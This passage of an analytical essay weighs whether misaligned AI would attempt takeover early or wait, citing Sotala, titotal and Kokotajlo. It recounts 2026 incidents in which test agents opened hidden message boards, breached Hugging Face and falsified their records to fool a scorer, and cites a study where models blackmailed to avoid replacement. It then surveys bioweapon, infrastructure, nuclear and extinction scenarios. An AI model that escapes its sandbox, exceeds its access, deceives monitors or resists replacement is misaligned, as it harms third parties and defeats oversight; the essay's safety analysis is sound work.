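| 1% | 7th | 6% | 1% | 93% |
| 10% | 5th | 34% | 7% | 59% |
| 30% | 4th | 66% | 10% | 24% |
| 60% | 1st | 0% | 90% | 10% |

When the risk is 10 or 30 per cent, the system is several times more likely to disappear quietly than to fail in public. A long time without failed attempts is therefore weak evidence that no system has gaining power as a goal.

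Developers have some influence over this risk. If a company replaces its models often, or withdraws any model that behaves suspiciously, a hostile system has less reason to wait and may attack earlier, when it is weaker. In the table, raising the risk from 30 to 60 per cent makes a successful takeover less than half as likely but a failed attack nine times as likely.

The rule gives the best time to attack, but whether attacking is better than peace depends on the gains and losses in the attack inequality. The rule also assumes replacement is a complete loss. If the next model will have the same goals, the old one can leave the attempt to its successor and has less reason to hurry.

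### Why some systems might attack too early

Sotala imagines two AI systems that could each gain a decisive advantage if they prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to act first, so each has a reason to attack even when its chance of success is low. Sotala calls these conflicts "wars of the desperate AIs".

An AI system may also aim for less than control of the world. Sotala suggests that it might only try to become independent enough to resist takeovers by stronger AIs. It could attempt that long before it had any chance of defeating humanity.

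Other systems would have less reason to act quickly. Sotala points out that people might release an AI on purpose, or put it in charge of a large company because competitors were doing the same. Owners who trusted a system this much would be unlikely to replace it, so it could wait before acting.

Some systems might attack early by mistake. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal argues that the most overconfident AI will probably attack first and alert everyone to the danger. The essay is named after a video-game player who charges into battle before his team is ready.

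An AI could be brilliant at mathematics and still misjudge its chances against humanity. It would have to predict how billions of people would respond, and it could not test much of its plan without risking discovery. Very intelligent people make serious errors outside their own subjects, and titotal sees no reason why every AI would avoid them.

To illustrate the argument, titotal simulated a thousand AIs secretly preparing to attack. Each actually needs ten years of preparation. Their estimates of that time average ten years, with a standard deviation of two years, so about two-thirds fall between eight and twelve years. The AI with the lowest estimate attacks first. In repeated runs, the first attack most often came after about 3.8 years, far short of the ten the attacker needed.

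With only ten AIs, the first attack most often came after about 7.5 years, while with three it had a reasonable chance of being on time. In this model, each AI has an even chance of overestimating the time it needs, and the first to attack is ready only if all of them overestimate. That happens one time in eight with three AIs and about one time in a thousand with ten.

In a second simulation, developers release AIs one after another over five years. Later AIs need less preparation and estimate more accurately how much they need. The first attack typically came after 1.7 years, before developers had released the better systems. It came from an early system that underestimated the preparation time it needed by about 7.6 years.

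These figures are illustrations, as titotal stresses. They assume that the AIs make mistakes independently, which copies of one model probably would not. If shared errors accounted for nine-tenths of the variation in the first simulation, the earliest of the thousand AIs would attack after about eight years on average, so a thousand similar systems would give much less warning than a thousand different ones.

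A cautious AI could also allow for its own errors by adding four years to its estimate, which would reduce its chance of attacking too early to about 2 per cent. But among a thousand such AIs, about 23 would still attack too early. The delay would also give developers more time to replace them.

titotal's reply to this objection is that some AIs would not be so cautious. An AI that maximised expected value might accept a one-in-a-million chance of success if the prize were large enough, though the essay considers such extreme systems unlikely. A less capable AI might be especially desperate because it knew that a better model would soon replace it. One failed attack could also provoke others, if the remaining systems expected people to tighten security.

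titotal accepts that a very fast takeoff would defeat the argument, because an AI could go from harmless to unstoppable before anyone saw a failure. A secret coalition of AIs might also restrain its reckless members, but titotal thinks that people might detect the coalition and that its members would be tempted to betray it.

In *The bullseye framework*, a broader case against AI doom, titotal concedes that less powerful AIs might be less likely to want to take over the world, because they would correctly see that they had no chance. This concession is more damaging, because it would mean that the systems most likely to fail at a takeover are among the least likely to attempt one.

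The same essay considers an AI whose developers are about to rewrite its goals. A system determined to achieve one fixed goal might rebel at once, because the rewrite would threaten that goal, while a system with flexible goals might not care. How strongly a system would resist replacement therefore depends on how it was trained, as well as on how often companies release new models.

### Why the first attempt might succeed

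Kokotajlo has argued that there may be no failed takeover to learn from, even if AI improves gradually. He distinguishes three abilities an AI could have: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether it can take over yet. If an AI becomes good at deception and at judging its chances before it becomes good at takeover, it will keep quiet until it is likely to succeed.

He compares the situation to a mutiny. Sailors who plan to seize a ship say nothing to the captain while they are too few to succeed. Their strength may grow steadily as morale falls, but the captain doesn't see a series of small, failed mutinies first.

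Someone who debated this with Kokotajlo agreed that people might never see an AI try and fail to take over the world, but he expected lesser warnings. Assuming gradual progress and no solution to the problem by the time AI could do such damage, he gave a 20 per cent chance of a failed takeover. He gave a 60 per cent chance of an incident on the scale of an AI blowing up a building after hiding its plans, and a 90 per cent chance of an AI committing ordinary crimes such as embezzlement. Kokotajlo also expected minor warnings, and the two disagreed mainly about how much anyone would learn from them.

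The answer depends mainly on the order in which the three abilities arrive. Deception probably comes before takeover, because lying doesn't require factories or armies. It is harder to say when an AI will become good at judging its chances of success. Those would depend on secret defences, the loyalty of other AI systems and the reactions of governments, all of which could remain uncertain however intelligent the AI was.

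Good judgement also does not guarantee that a system will wait. A system that knows its chance of success is only 10 per cent will still attack if it expects its chance to be lower later. In Kokotajlo's example, mutineers whose ship will reach port tomorrow cannot wait until they have won over the whole crew. His argument that a system would wait is most convincing for one that faces little risk of replacement, or that expects its successors to continue its work.

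Both sides have a reason to care about AI systems that overestimate their chances of success. But an AI that underestimates its chances waits too long, and its developers may delete it without learning what it was planning. Because this second kind of error goes unseen, failed attacks will make AI systems look more reckless than they are.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known incident began as a test in July 2026, when OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to use one particular flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data called a flag. Tens of thousands of agents worked on such tasks in parallel, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another.

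*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had access to records of about 1,300 agents, including the reasoning the agents wrote out before acting.

On 8 July, one agent found a way to leave messages for other agents. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

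The agents first got into Hugging Face's systems on the morning of 11 July and went much further that afternoon. Of 533 agents that had already been using the message board for some hours, more than 90 per cent joined in. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all those that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators. The investigators suspect some outside process ended their runs, but they do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

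Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company had found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether they had reached customers' data. Wijk and colleagues later reported that the agents had obtained private database records and code repositories. The breach was serious for one company but fell far short of a partial catastrophe.

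OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model that was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol and ran with reduced safeguards. According to Wijk and colleagues, this model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the safeguards on its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not test this, but thought the missing safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

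OpenAI's agents had misbehaved before the attack. They had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 4 July, their activity caused an outage, and OpenAI paused some of its tests, erased the messages and restarted the tests on 7 July. A day later, the agents were using a new board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. After Hugging Face shut the agents out, they compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

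### What the agents were trying to achieve

Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to cheat on the test. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the agents expected to find the benchmark's solutions on its servers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent was not trying to break things and behaved with some caution.

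Wijk and colleagues agree that the purpose was cheating, but found that most agents were not looking for answers. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. It was usually agents with impossible tasks that started looking for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task.

The agents held back these flags because they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. But OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have received full marks without the attack by submitting the flags they already had.

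Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. About 60 agents appeared to be motivated mainly by understanding the scorer, and about 30 by finding solutions or records.

The classifier also labeled 66 of the 100 as having a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 as wanting to help other agents or strengthen the group. The interest in credentials and infrastructure resembles the hoarding of Omohundro's chess-playing AI, but here the resources served the narrow aim of passing a test. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

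These incidents show that a system can start a large attack for a small reason, without any prospect of domination. They don't show that any system wished to rule the world. Barrett and Baum's conditions about takeoff and decisive advantage were irrelevant to whether these agents acted.

### How the agents weighed risk

OpenAI gave each agent a limited budget and ended its run when it submitted an answer or used up that budget, so the incident is a rough, accidental test of the waiting rule. Some coordinating agents sought out others with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that could keep them from completing their own tasks. The agents they persuaded had little to gain by waiting, because their runs were about to end anyway.

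Many of these volunteers also thought they had already failed, because they expected the scorer to disqualify any agent that had seen its flag too soon. One agent still had a very large budget but reasoned that its own prospects were close to zero and that sacrificing them was rational. This matches the attack inequality, under which an agent with almost nothing to lose can have reason to act even when its odds of success are poor.

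But the waiting rule describes a system that wants to win for itself, and these agents often accepted a loss to help others. Some set up programs to send information about the scorer to the message board after their own runs ended. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. If a power-seeking AI behaved like this, replacing it would not end its plan, and it would have less reason to act early. Replacing systems would make waiting less attractive only if companies also prevented one system from handing its work to the next.

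The agents' judgement was uneven. On 9 July, one agent urged another to try to trigger a restart of its own computing environment. The second agent agreed and never returned. The others warned against repeating the experiment and became more careful. Some later predicted when further restarts would happen, based on very little evidence, and were wrong.

Another agent was more careful. It had planned to interfere with the scoring process but calculated that this would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and might ruin its result in more than 20 per cent, so it removed the program it had prepared and submitted its answer.

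These examples give some support to both titotal and Kokotajlo, since some agents acted rashly on bad estimates while at least one worked out the odds and held back. The failed experiment on 9 July also complicates titotal's claim that a reckless AI ruins the plans of the others, because a failure can warn people but can also show other AI systems what to avoid.

### How much the agents hid

The agents studied by Wijk and colleagues put a lot of effort into falsifying the records of their own actions. At least 20 per cent showed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7 per cent falsified some part of their record. All the successful falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

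The agents were mainly trying to fool the automated scorer. They often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks but rarely about how to avoid detection by people. There were a few exceptions, such as an agent that gave harmful code an innocent description. A system with a long-term plan to take power would have had much more reason to hide from its developers.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but most carried on. One refused to take part, another avoided actions that could have shut down Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. Between three and six considered telling a human what was happening, but none did.

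These findings may understate how much the agents hid. The records were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and once failed to make clear that an action was malicious. They could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. The scope they agreed with OpenAI also excluded whether the same agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

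### Other incidents in 2026

Lemieux and Abouzeid examined 18 incidents from 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face. Several took place between 25 and 28 July, during tests in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given agents internet access. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In one case, they invented identities to persuade the volunteer maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, so the attempt did no harm.

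This case involved an attempt to deceive a person, which was rare at Hugging Face. It also shows that uncommon behaviour can become a regular problem over many runs. Unauthorised actions occurred in about 8 per cent of the runs. If that rate held and the runs were independent, any 50 runs would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one with an unauthorised action. The same arithmetic applies to titotal's overconfident attacker, since an AI that nearly always behaves well may still fail somewhere when companies run it thousands of times.

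Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, which may have led them to treat real targets as part of the exercise. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that 15 computers installed. Anthropic described some of the behaviour as reckless, meaning the model continued despite likely harm, and some as biased reasoning, meaning it interpreted evidence selectively to justify continuing.

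Some of the incidents began with ordinary tasks rather than hacking tests. An independent laboratory found that, as early as March, agents asked to retrieve data had searched public data providers for security flaws when they could not get the data in the normal way. Agents in later incidents did the same to government data services. A developer therefore cannot prevent such behaviour just by keeping its models away from hacking exercises.

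The closest evidence on how AI responds to a threat of replacement comes from a 2025 experiment that Lemieux and Abouzeid cite. Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models in simulated companies and gave them reason to expect replacement. The models sometimes chose to blackmail someone or leak information, which fits the idea that a higher risk of replacement encourages early action. However, the companies were fictional, and the models may have recognised the test.

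Lemieux and Abouzeid offer a simpler explanation for the 2026 incidents, based on the sociologist Robert Merton's 1938 argument that people invent their own methods when society stresses a goal but blocks the legitimate ways of reaching it. In each of the main groups of incidents, an agent had a goal, found the permitted route closed and looked for another. Lemieux and Abouzeid do not claim to have proved that this caused the behaviour, but it explains why the agents acted when they met an obstacle, and it does not require them to have made any calculation about power.

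### How far the incidents support either side

People who expect early, failed attempts can point out that AI systems already sometimes take drastic action when they have no chance of dominating anyone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also acted on a false belief about the scorer. If systems this capable can misjudge a test, others may misjudge their chances against humanity. The agents' mistakes are evidence against Kokotajlo's view that AI systems will have good judgement before they are able to take over, although later models may judge better.

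The incidents are weaker evidence for titotal's prediction that many different systems will fail separately, because seven hundred copies of one model that make the same mistake together are more like one attacker than seven hundred. About 95 per cent of the Hugging Face attackers were copies of one model. They cooperated within hours, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of free-riding.

People who share Kokotajlo's concern can point out that the agents quickly learned to falsify records, when they were still far from being able to take over anything. The agents were trying to mislead a scorer, but human investigators later read the same records. Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out that they missed more sophisticated falsification. AI systems may therefore be getting good at deception early, as Kokotajlo's argument requires.

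Neither side can infer much from the Hugging Face attack about a system that seeks power and can wait. The agents there were trying to pass a test within a few days, and a high score would have been no use to them after their runs ended, so they had little reason to wait for years or hide from people. An AI with a longer plan might have avoided the attack because it would attract attention.

The record also contains only behaviour that someone noticed and disclosed, as Lemieux and Abouzeid warn. It cannot include a hostile system that is waiting to act and has done nothing suspicious, so the absence of such cases is not evidence against Kokotajlo's view.

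The incidents do little to change the balance between the two views. Suppose someone starts with even odds, and thinks incidents like these had a 90 per cent chance of happening if hostile systems tend to attack early and an 80 per cent chance if they tend to wait. After the incidents, that person should give the view that they attack early a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent. The 90 and 80 per cent figures are invented, but any realistic ones would be close together, because both views allow for blunders by systems that are not seeking power.

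The incidents are better evidence for a danger that the waiting rule leaves out: an AI that breaks rules whenever they block its task. Such an AI does not consider whether its odds would be better later. How much harm it does depends on its task and on what it can access when a rule blocks it.

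## How AI could kill millions without any system dominating the world

An AI system can do great harm without seeking power. People can misuse an obedient system, and a system built with good intentions can fail at a task that many lives depend on. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides the causes of AI disasters into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. Systemic risks come from interactions among many systems and institutions, without anyone intending the result.

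The table shows how misuse, error or a misaligned system could start each of four kinds of disaster.

| | Deliberate misuse | Error | Misaligned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological weapons** | A group uses AI to make one | A laboratory working with AI lets a dangerous organism escape | A system persuades or pays people to make one |
| **Attacks on infrastructure** | A state or a gang uses AI to break in | A cyberweapon spreads beyond its target | A system breaks in to get something it needs for another task |
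| **Military escalation** | Someone uses AI to fake evidence of an attack | Officers trust a false warning from an AI system | A system deceives the people who control the weapons |
| **Failure of widely used systems** | A saboteur tampers with a popular model | A faulty update reaches every user at once | Copies of one model pursue the same unintended aim |

None of these disasters requires a misaligned system or one that nobody can stop, although a misaligned system could cause any of them. Among the people in the second column, governments that fear retaliation are much easier to deter than terrorists who expect to die. Deterrence can't prevent the errors in the third column, because nobody chooses to make them.

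Ten million deaths is a high threshold, even for historical disasters. Grey and Segerie put the death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic at 50 to 100 million, well above the threshold. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* estimates that smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520, which falls short of it. Both disasters were epidemics, and because a disease multiplies as it spreads, a small release can do far more damage than the effort behind it would suggest.

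### Biological weapons

For a biological attack to kill millions, someone must want to carry it out, obtain or make a suitable organism, produce enough of it and release it. The disease must then spread faster than health services can contain it. Successful attacks have been very rare. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism. Those who do seldom have the expertise and resources for a biological weapon.

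Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that AI will give people who already want to kill on a large scale the expertise to do it. If many such people had an easy way to kill millions, he wrote, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera explains why building a bioweapon may not be easy, even with AI. A project with seven steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of working, has less than a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. AI can help with research and planning, but most of the other steps are physical work that requires equipment and hands-on experience. Olvera argues that improving a few steps does little to raise the project's chance of success while the others stay difficult.

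A small chance of success is less reassuring if many groups try. If 100 independent groups each had a 0.8 per cent chance, there would be a 54 per cent chance that at least one would succeed. The risk therefore depends on how many groups try as well as on how much AI helps each of them.

The best evidence on how much AI helps beginners comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. Of these, 77, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

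The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told them which methods or materials to use. The virus they were trying to make is not known to cause disease.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, which was the study's main measure, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells: 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, and they did so about six days earlier. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

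Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI might have slightly reduced the participants' chances of success or more than doubled them.

The trial could not reliably detect a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Far fewer participants succeeded in both groups, which left only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the central tasks. The result is good evidence that those models did not give beginners a huge benefit, but it does little to show that they gave none.

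A 1.4-fold benefit could still matter a great deal if it applied to every step. In Olvera's example, it would raise the chance of success at each of the seven steps from 50 to 70 per cent, and the chance of completing the project from 0.8 to 8 per cent. If AI helped with only two steps, the chance of completing the project would rise to 1.5 per cent. The trial doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, because it covered only part of such a project. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and separated the tasks from one another.

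The models are also out of date. RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. If bad advice contributed to the participants' failures, newer, more accurate models could remove this obstacle, though they would not help much if the participants failed only because they lacked manual skill.

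AI gives beginners much more help with biology on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an experiment in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* compares scores on a 322-question test on troubleshooting virology experiments. Leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took, novices using AI scored 28 per cent, and recent models working alone scored 55 to 61 per cent.

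The novices did much worse than the models could do alone, perhaps because they didn't know what to ask or when to trust the answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology could do better at both. They also start with more of the practical skills. A trial of novices therefore leaves out the people to whom AI might give the most dangerous help.

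In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all strengthened their safeguards as a precaution, because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. They had not found that anyone had used the models this way. That December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own, obtaining materials for one or releasing a pathogen.

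Several defences could stop an attack or limit the deaths. Companies can restrict access to their models, suppliers can check who is ordering synthetic DNA, and health services can detect outbreaks and isolate the sick. The United States has introduced new rules on DNA orders. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The same article reports RAND's view that no single safeguard is enough.

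Deterrence also helps prevent attacks, but the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American advisory group, warns that AI might design organisms that existing methods can't trace to an attacker. This would weaken deterrence against governments, which have the most to lose from being identified. It would matter less for a terrorist who planned to claim responsibility.

### Attacks on infrastructure

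A cyberattack on a power grid or a water system would kill people mainly by depriving them of necessities. Grey and Segerie list AI-generated malware that cripples a country's critical infrastructure as a possible catastrophe. To cause millions of deaths, attackers would have to cut off electricity, water or food across a very large area and prevent repairs for a long time. In a region of 500 million people, an outage would cause 500,000 deaths if it killed one person in a thousand, and ten million if it killed one in fifty.

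Infrastructure is hard to disable on that scale because different plants use different equipment. An attacker who gets into a company's office computers may still be unable to control its pumps or generators, and workers can operate some equipment by hand. Even Stuxnet, designed for one kind of target, probably missed most of the centrifuges it could have damaged.

AI could make it easier to attack many different targets at once, since each copy of a system can study a different one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that hundreds of copies can cooperate in breaking into a real company, though they took data and did not damage machinery. There is now strong evidence that AI can break into computers, but only weak evidence that it could keep a continent without power for weeks.

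The length of the outage would depend on what the attackers damaged. Engineers can often restore software from a backup, but large electrical transformers can take a year or more to replace. An attack that destroyed many transformers would therefore be far more dangerous than one that only shut down computers.

A government able to do this would also have to expect retaliation, possibly military. Deterrence substantially protects states against such attacks by other states. It protects less against a criminal group that nobody can trace, or an AI agent that accidentally damages a power company while looking for data.

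### Military escalation

AI could help start a nuclear war just by producing one false report during a crisis. Such a war could kill tens of millions of people, and AI would not have to invent anything, because governments already have the weapons.

A RAND team considered three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. A government might deliberately give AI a role in nuclear decisions. An AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, with propaganda that persuades them a strike is necessary or with false technical data. Or an AI might gain control of nuclear systems through their computers, if safeguards had weakened.

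The first of these requires only misplaced trust. In the second, a human could use AI to carry out the deception. The third might involve a misaligned system or one working for an attacker.

A computer nearly caused such an error long before modern AI. In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. An AI system that combined reports from many sensors might have caught the mistake, or it might have presented the false alarm so convincingly that he believed it. Petrov also needed time to doubt the report, and SIPRI warns that AI may leave leaders less time to decide.

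The damage would depend on the kind of war that followed. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* points out that some nuclear wars, such as one involving a few explosions high in the atmosphere, would not be global catastrophes. Attacks on large cities could kill millions directly, and smoke from the fires might reduce harvests far away. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, explain that uncertainty grows at every step from the exchange of weapons to its effects on society. Nobody can predict how leaders would behave, or how markets and trade would respond.

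Of the four kinds of disaster, nuclear war could most directly lead from a single mistake to ten million deaths. It is much less clear that AI makes such a war more likely, because systems that produce false alarms could also help officers recognise them.

### The failure of widely used systems

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that essential institutions may become more likely to fail together when they share AI models, infrastructure or ways of making decisions.

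Suppose ten electricity companies each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten companies fail on the same day is one in a hundred million trillion. If all ten use the same model and the fault is in the model, the chance is one in a hundred.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. An ordinary mistake by one supplier disrupted services around the world in a morning, but it did not come close to causing mass death, because most services recovered before their absence became dangerous.

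AI could make recovery harder in two ways. A model that gave slightly wrong advice to thousands of hospitals might do harm for months before anyone noticed, whereas a computer crash is obvious. Staff might also have lost the skills to work without the model. Companies can reduce both dangers by keeping older systems working, using models from different developers and comparing the models' results.

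A failure of this kind seems unlikely to kill ten million people by itself. To do so, it would have to affect something people cannot do without, such as food supplies, and last for weeks. It would be more dangerous during a war or an epidemic.

### Why killing everyone is much harder

An attack that killed ten million people would kill about one in 800 of the world's population. Killing everyone else would take more than repeating the same attack, because the survivors would be the people it was worst at reaching, and they would know about the danger. Evidence that AI could start a disaster is therefore not enough to show that it could cause extinction. As Sienicki and Sienicki put it, an argument for extinction must explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

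In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer, who also studied ways of stopping a rogue AI, describes leading a RAND team made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to humanity's survival, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They then tried to prove themselves wrong by finding such a scenario.

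*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, examines whether an AI could kill every human being through nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate. It does not assess whether an AI would try, and it does not count a collapse of society that leaves survivors.

**Nuclear weapons.** The team found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. There are too few to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the usable farmland. Setting fire to the areas with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The war would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive and might rebuild.

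Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. To leave only 4,000, a disease would have to kill all but one person in two million. Vermeer's team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, and that AI could spread them around the world quickly. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to find them and kill them in some other way.

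The team could neither determine whether this was a likely route to extinction nor rule it out. They noted that an AI would need either human helpers or capable robots to do the physical work. If it killed the people who maintained its power supply and computers, it would probably shut down before it could finish.

**Geoengineering.** The team thinks ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move to cooler places, including the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

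The team called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis. They were less clear about what AI would add. Someone would have to organise chemical production on a huge scale and hide its purpose from international monitors throughout.

An attacker could also combine methods. For example, a disease might not have to kill more than 99 per cent of people if the attacker also launched nuclear weapons at places where survivors lived.

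### What the AI would need

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all four of the following:

1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing until it was too late to stop it.
4. The ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

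Vermeer wrote that each of the scenarios would be "immensely challenging to carry out" and that none could happen by accident. But he thought someone might build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. He concluded that AI could conceivably cause extinction, but he did not think this justified stopping AI development, given its likely benefits. He recommended reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most dangerous gases, watching for new diseases and funding research on AI safety.

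Partial catastrophes like those described earlier can happen even when most of the four requirements for extinction are missing. Someone using AI to start an epidemic, for example, needs only enough control to release the disease once. Nobody has to survive afterwards to keep the computers running, and an epidemic can also start by accident.

The list does not include the power to defeat everyone in a war. An AI might stay hidden until a disease had destroyed governments and armies, and then face only scattered survivors. It would not need a decisive advantage to begin, because the disaster would give it one. This is a narrow exception to the claim that a total catastrophe requires an unstoppable system, because the AI would still have to be unstoppable by the end.

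A search of this kind can find a route to extinction but cannot prove that none exists. Critics of the RAND study object that an AI much more intelligent than the researchers would have no reason to limit itself to three methods that people already know about. This is a fair point about what the study can show, but the objection would be stronger if the critics could describe a fourth method. If they don't have to, no analysis of known dangers could count against their view.

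### Losing control first

A more serious reply to RAND is that an AI could take control of humanity first and kill people later, if it wanted to. Conquerors rarely need to kill everyone in a country, because a population may give up when it expects further resistance to fail. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in May 1940, about 1,150 people died, and the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered. That is roughly one death for every 8,000 people, not counting soldiers killed in the days before.

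Loss of control would make all of RAND's four requirements easier to meet except the first, the objective of causing extinction. An AI that governed the world would already control the world's weapons and factories. It would have much less need to hide, because nobody could stop it. It could order people to build the robots that would eventually replace them, and could wait centuries until the robots were ready.

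An AI might not need violence to gain control. It could steal money and hire people to do its physical work, or influence what people believe until few of them wanted to resist. RAND's team accepted that an AI could use human helpers, so the disagreement is mainly about the order of events. The team imagined an AI that had to finish killing everyone before its support collapsed, but an AI that already controlled a working society would not have that deadline.

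The Dutch surrender supports this argument less than it first appears to. Germany already had a much larger army in the country, so its threat to bomb other cities was believable. An AI would first have to become equally threatening to the whole world while governments and rival systems resisted it. The Netherlands also recovered its independence after five years because other countries defeated Germany. Humanity would have no outside ally, but its loss of control would still be permanent only if no country, resistance movement or rival AI could later reverse it.

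Today's AI cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as reported in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do that, AI would have to become much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

That list omits two of RAND's requirements for extinction, since an AI can take control without wanting anyone to die and can keep people alive to maintain its machines. Loss of control is therefore easier to cause than extinction in these respects, even though both count as total catastrophes. It can also happen without an attack, through the gradual takeover Sotala describes. Sienicki and Sienicki add that handing decisions to AI is not enough to make loss of control permanent, because people may still be able to replace the systems or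 take the decisions back.

The chance of a total catastrophe is the sum of two parts:

P(total) = P(permanent loss of control) + P(extinction without earlier loss of control).

RAND's study is a good reason to think the second part is small. It gives almost no evidence about the first part, which includes every case where an AI takes control and kills people later. Someone who expects AI to take over the world could therefore accept all of RAND's findings about bombs, diseases and gases and still be almost as worried.

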